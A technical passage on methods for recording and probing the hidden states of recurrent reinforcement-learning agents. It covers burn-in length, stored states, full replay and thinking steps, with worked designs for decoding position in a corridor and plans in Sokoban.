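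Burn-in uses the current weights, which partly corrects for stale stored states, but it takes extra computing time. According to *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow*, R2D2 trained on fragments of 80 steps after a burn-in of 40, so a third of its image processing went into rebuilding memory. The network had still processed only 40 earlier observations when it reached the first step of each fragment.

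R2D2 quadrupled the previous best result on 57 Atari games. That result reflects the whole agent, so it doesn't show how much the better hidden states contributed. Morad, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids*, conclude more generally that stored states and burn-in both improve returns, which suggests that starting from a hidden state of zeros does some harm.

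*Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* introduces RISE, which uses a 160-step context. Adding stored states or another 80 steps of burn-in made little difference to its scores on five Atari games. This suggests that extra history stops helping at some point, but the test measured scores, and two networks can play equally well with different activations.

Others have tried to keep the stored states up to date. *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) describes an algorithm that can recompute them before each pass through the training data. Schlegel and colleagues adjust them by gradient descent along with the weights. They also learn each episode's initial hidden state, so a replay of one of their agents that started from zeros would generally be wrong from the first step.

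Morad and colleagues avoid fragments by joining complete episodes into one long sequence and resetting the memory at each episode boundary. Their method works for a class of recurrent networks whose updates can be combined in parallel, which makes long sequences practical.

### What carries over to recording

R2D2 was designed to improve learning. When activations are recorded with frozen weights, stored hidden states don't go stale, so they are the better choice whenever they exist. Burn-in is useful when nobody saved the hidden states, or when a researcher wants to replay one recording through several checkpoints.

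Replaying the whole episode is better still if the recording includes the start, and it can also take less computation. Suppose a researcher wants activations from every step of a 1,000-step episode. Rebuilding the memory before each step with a 160-step burn-in takes about 160,000 updates, while one pass from the beginning takes 1,000.

RISE also suggests a way to save time. It passes each image through a fixed, pretrained network once and stores the output, which never changes. In an agent with frozen weights, every layer before the memory is fixed too, so a researcher can process the images once and reuse the outputs in as many burn-ins as necessary. In RISE, the stored outputs for a million images take up about 2 gigabytes.

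### How long a burn-in has to be

The right length depends on how quickly the network forgets its starting state, which varies widely. *Tuning the burn-in phase in training recurrent neural networks improves their performance* assumes that the starting state's effect on the network's outputs shrinks at least as fast as λᵗ, up to a constant factor, with λ below 1. In tests on networks trained to model physical systems and forecast time series, this held with values of λ between 0.99 and 0.9999. λᵗ takes about 460 steps to fall to 1% when λ is 0.99, and about 46,000 when it is 0.9999.

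Much shorter burn-ins worked well in their training experiments. For a model of an electrical circuit, the best lengths were between 83 and 130 steps. With training windows of 200 steps, a burn-in of 110 steps reduced the error on new data by 79% compared with no burn-in. On another data set, training without a burn-in worked best when the windows were long. The assumption gives a cautious limit because it covers the slowest possible forgetting. Good training also doesn't require the starting error to disappear completely.

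A probe may need a longer burn-in than these results suggest, because the assumption is about the network's outputs, but a probe reads its hidden state. Two copies of an agent could choose the same actions while a part of their memory that barely affects those actions still differs. To find the right length, a researcher can take episodes with known hidden states, start the burn-in at different distances from the step of interest, and see when the probe's output matches its output on the live hidden state.

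The length of the training fragments is a first guess at how much history matters. Morad and colleagues point out that no learning signal crosses the boundary between fragments, so a network is unlikely to learn dependencies longer than one fragment. But it may still retain older information by accident, as Wang and colleagues' agents did in games where memory was useless.

A burn-in cannot recover an event that happened before it began. In one of the Atari games in the RISE study, a fisherman periodically gives a diver oxygen. The agent with recurrent memory swims away after a delivery and returns in time for the next, while the version without it often misses the oxygen. A burn-in that starts after the last delivery would probably lack the information the network needs to time its return.

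Burn-in works worst for position estimates. An agent that walks 100 steps of 0.25 m in a straight line ends 25 m from its starting point. A perfect integrator would estimate 10 m after a 40-step burn-in from zeros, and 20 m after 80 steps. The error disappears only if the burn-in covers the whole walk. Landmarks can correct it earlier, but then the probe mostly measures the network's response to landmarks. This failure follows from the arithmetic, and the burn-in study did not test it.

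### Thinking steps and matched moments

Thinking steps let a plan develop while the frame stays fixed, as they did in Sokoban. They are most useful when added to another design. For example, if a plan looks incomplete after a reset, repeating the frame a few times shows whether the network only needed more time.

Repeated frames can disturb other encodings. For example, a network that counts steps will count the thinking steps too. If the agent also takes an action as input, the researcher has to choose which action to supply with the repeated frames. For the blind navigator, "forward" with an unchanged position would resemble a collision, so a familiar "do nothing" action is better if the agent has one.

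A researcher can select matched moments without prescribing a stimulus, by recording many live episodes and keeping the steps at which the agent received the same observation. This is easy in the corridor, because every hallway cell after the first gives the same reading. Any difference between the hidden states at those steps must come from the agent's history.

Richer environments can require many more episodes. If a particular view occurs once in 500 steps and an episode lasts 100 steps, collecting 200 examples takes about 1,000 episodes. Requiring the two preceding observations to match as well, with a one-in-ten chance for each, raises this to 100,000. Camera images may never match exactly, so the researcher has to accept near matches and check that a probe trained on the images alone can't predict the variable. Some situations rarely or never occur. For example, a skilled Sokoban agent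 rarely pushes a box into a corner, so its live runs contain few examples of how it responds when this happens.

### When a plain recording is enough

A network without memory needs none of these precautions, as long as the recording contains its complete input, such as the whole stack of frames.

A plain recording is also enough for features that depend only on the current observation, if the researcher measures them before the network combines them with memory. In RISE, for example, one part of the network processes the last four frames, and a recurrent part processes the longer history. The network converts the recurrent output into numbers between 0 and 1 and multiplies the frame features by them. A frame feature is therefore the same in a live run and a replay before the multiplication, but it may differ afterwards. If its multiplier were 0.9 in the live run and 0.1 in the replay, the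 feature would be nine times weaker in the replay.

An exact replay is enough to train a new probe or examine another layer, but it can't show how the agent would respond to a different stimulus, which requires one of the other designs.

### Choosing a design for a position estimate and a plan

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an agent tracks its position along a featureless corridor, and whether two checkpoints of the agent do this equally well. The agent receives its previous action as input and moves 0.25 m per step. A burn-in is a poor choice unless it covers the whole episode, and thinking steps would add no information about movement.

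A live lead-in works well for this question. Each checkpoint starts from the same place and walks to the corridor entrance on its own, where the researcher saves its hidden state. Both checkpoints then receive the same 20 corridor views and 20 "forward" actions. These inputs are unlikely to contradict either checkpoint's history, because both are at the entrance and the corridor looks the same throughout.

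The researcher trains a separate position probe for each checkpoint on its live runs. If a checkpoint integrates its movements, its decoded position should advance by about 5 m. It could also advance because the checkpoint is only counting steps, so the researcher restores the saved state and supplies the same views with 20 "stay" actions. The decoded position should then stay where it was. This control works only if the agent has learned what "stay" does. The researcher should also report the error at the entrance separately from the error that accumulates in the corridor, because the entrance error comes from the lead-in.

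Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a later checkpoint of the Sokoban agent plans further ahead than an earlier one when one box is already on its target. The two checkpoints solve levels differently, so their live runs would rarely produce the same boards. A fixed set of 500 half-finished boards is reasonable here because each board shows everything the agent needs. The researcher resets the agent's memory before each board, gives it five thinking steps, and decodes the plan. Afterwards, the researcher lets the agent play from that board to get the labels.

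The reset could still put one checkpoint at a greater disadvantage than the other. To check this, the researcher takes 100 half-finished boards from each checkpoint's own live runs and decodes the plan twice, once from the saved hidden state and once after a reset and five thinking steps. The researcher then scores each plan against what the agent does when it continues from that same state. If the two scores are similar for both checkpoints, including on long routes, the fixed boards are good enough. If the reset lowers one checkpoint's score more, the researcher should instead compare plans decoded from the saved live states, on boards with a similar number of pushes left.
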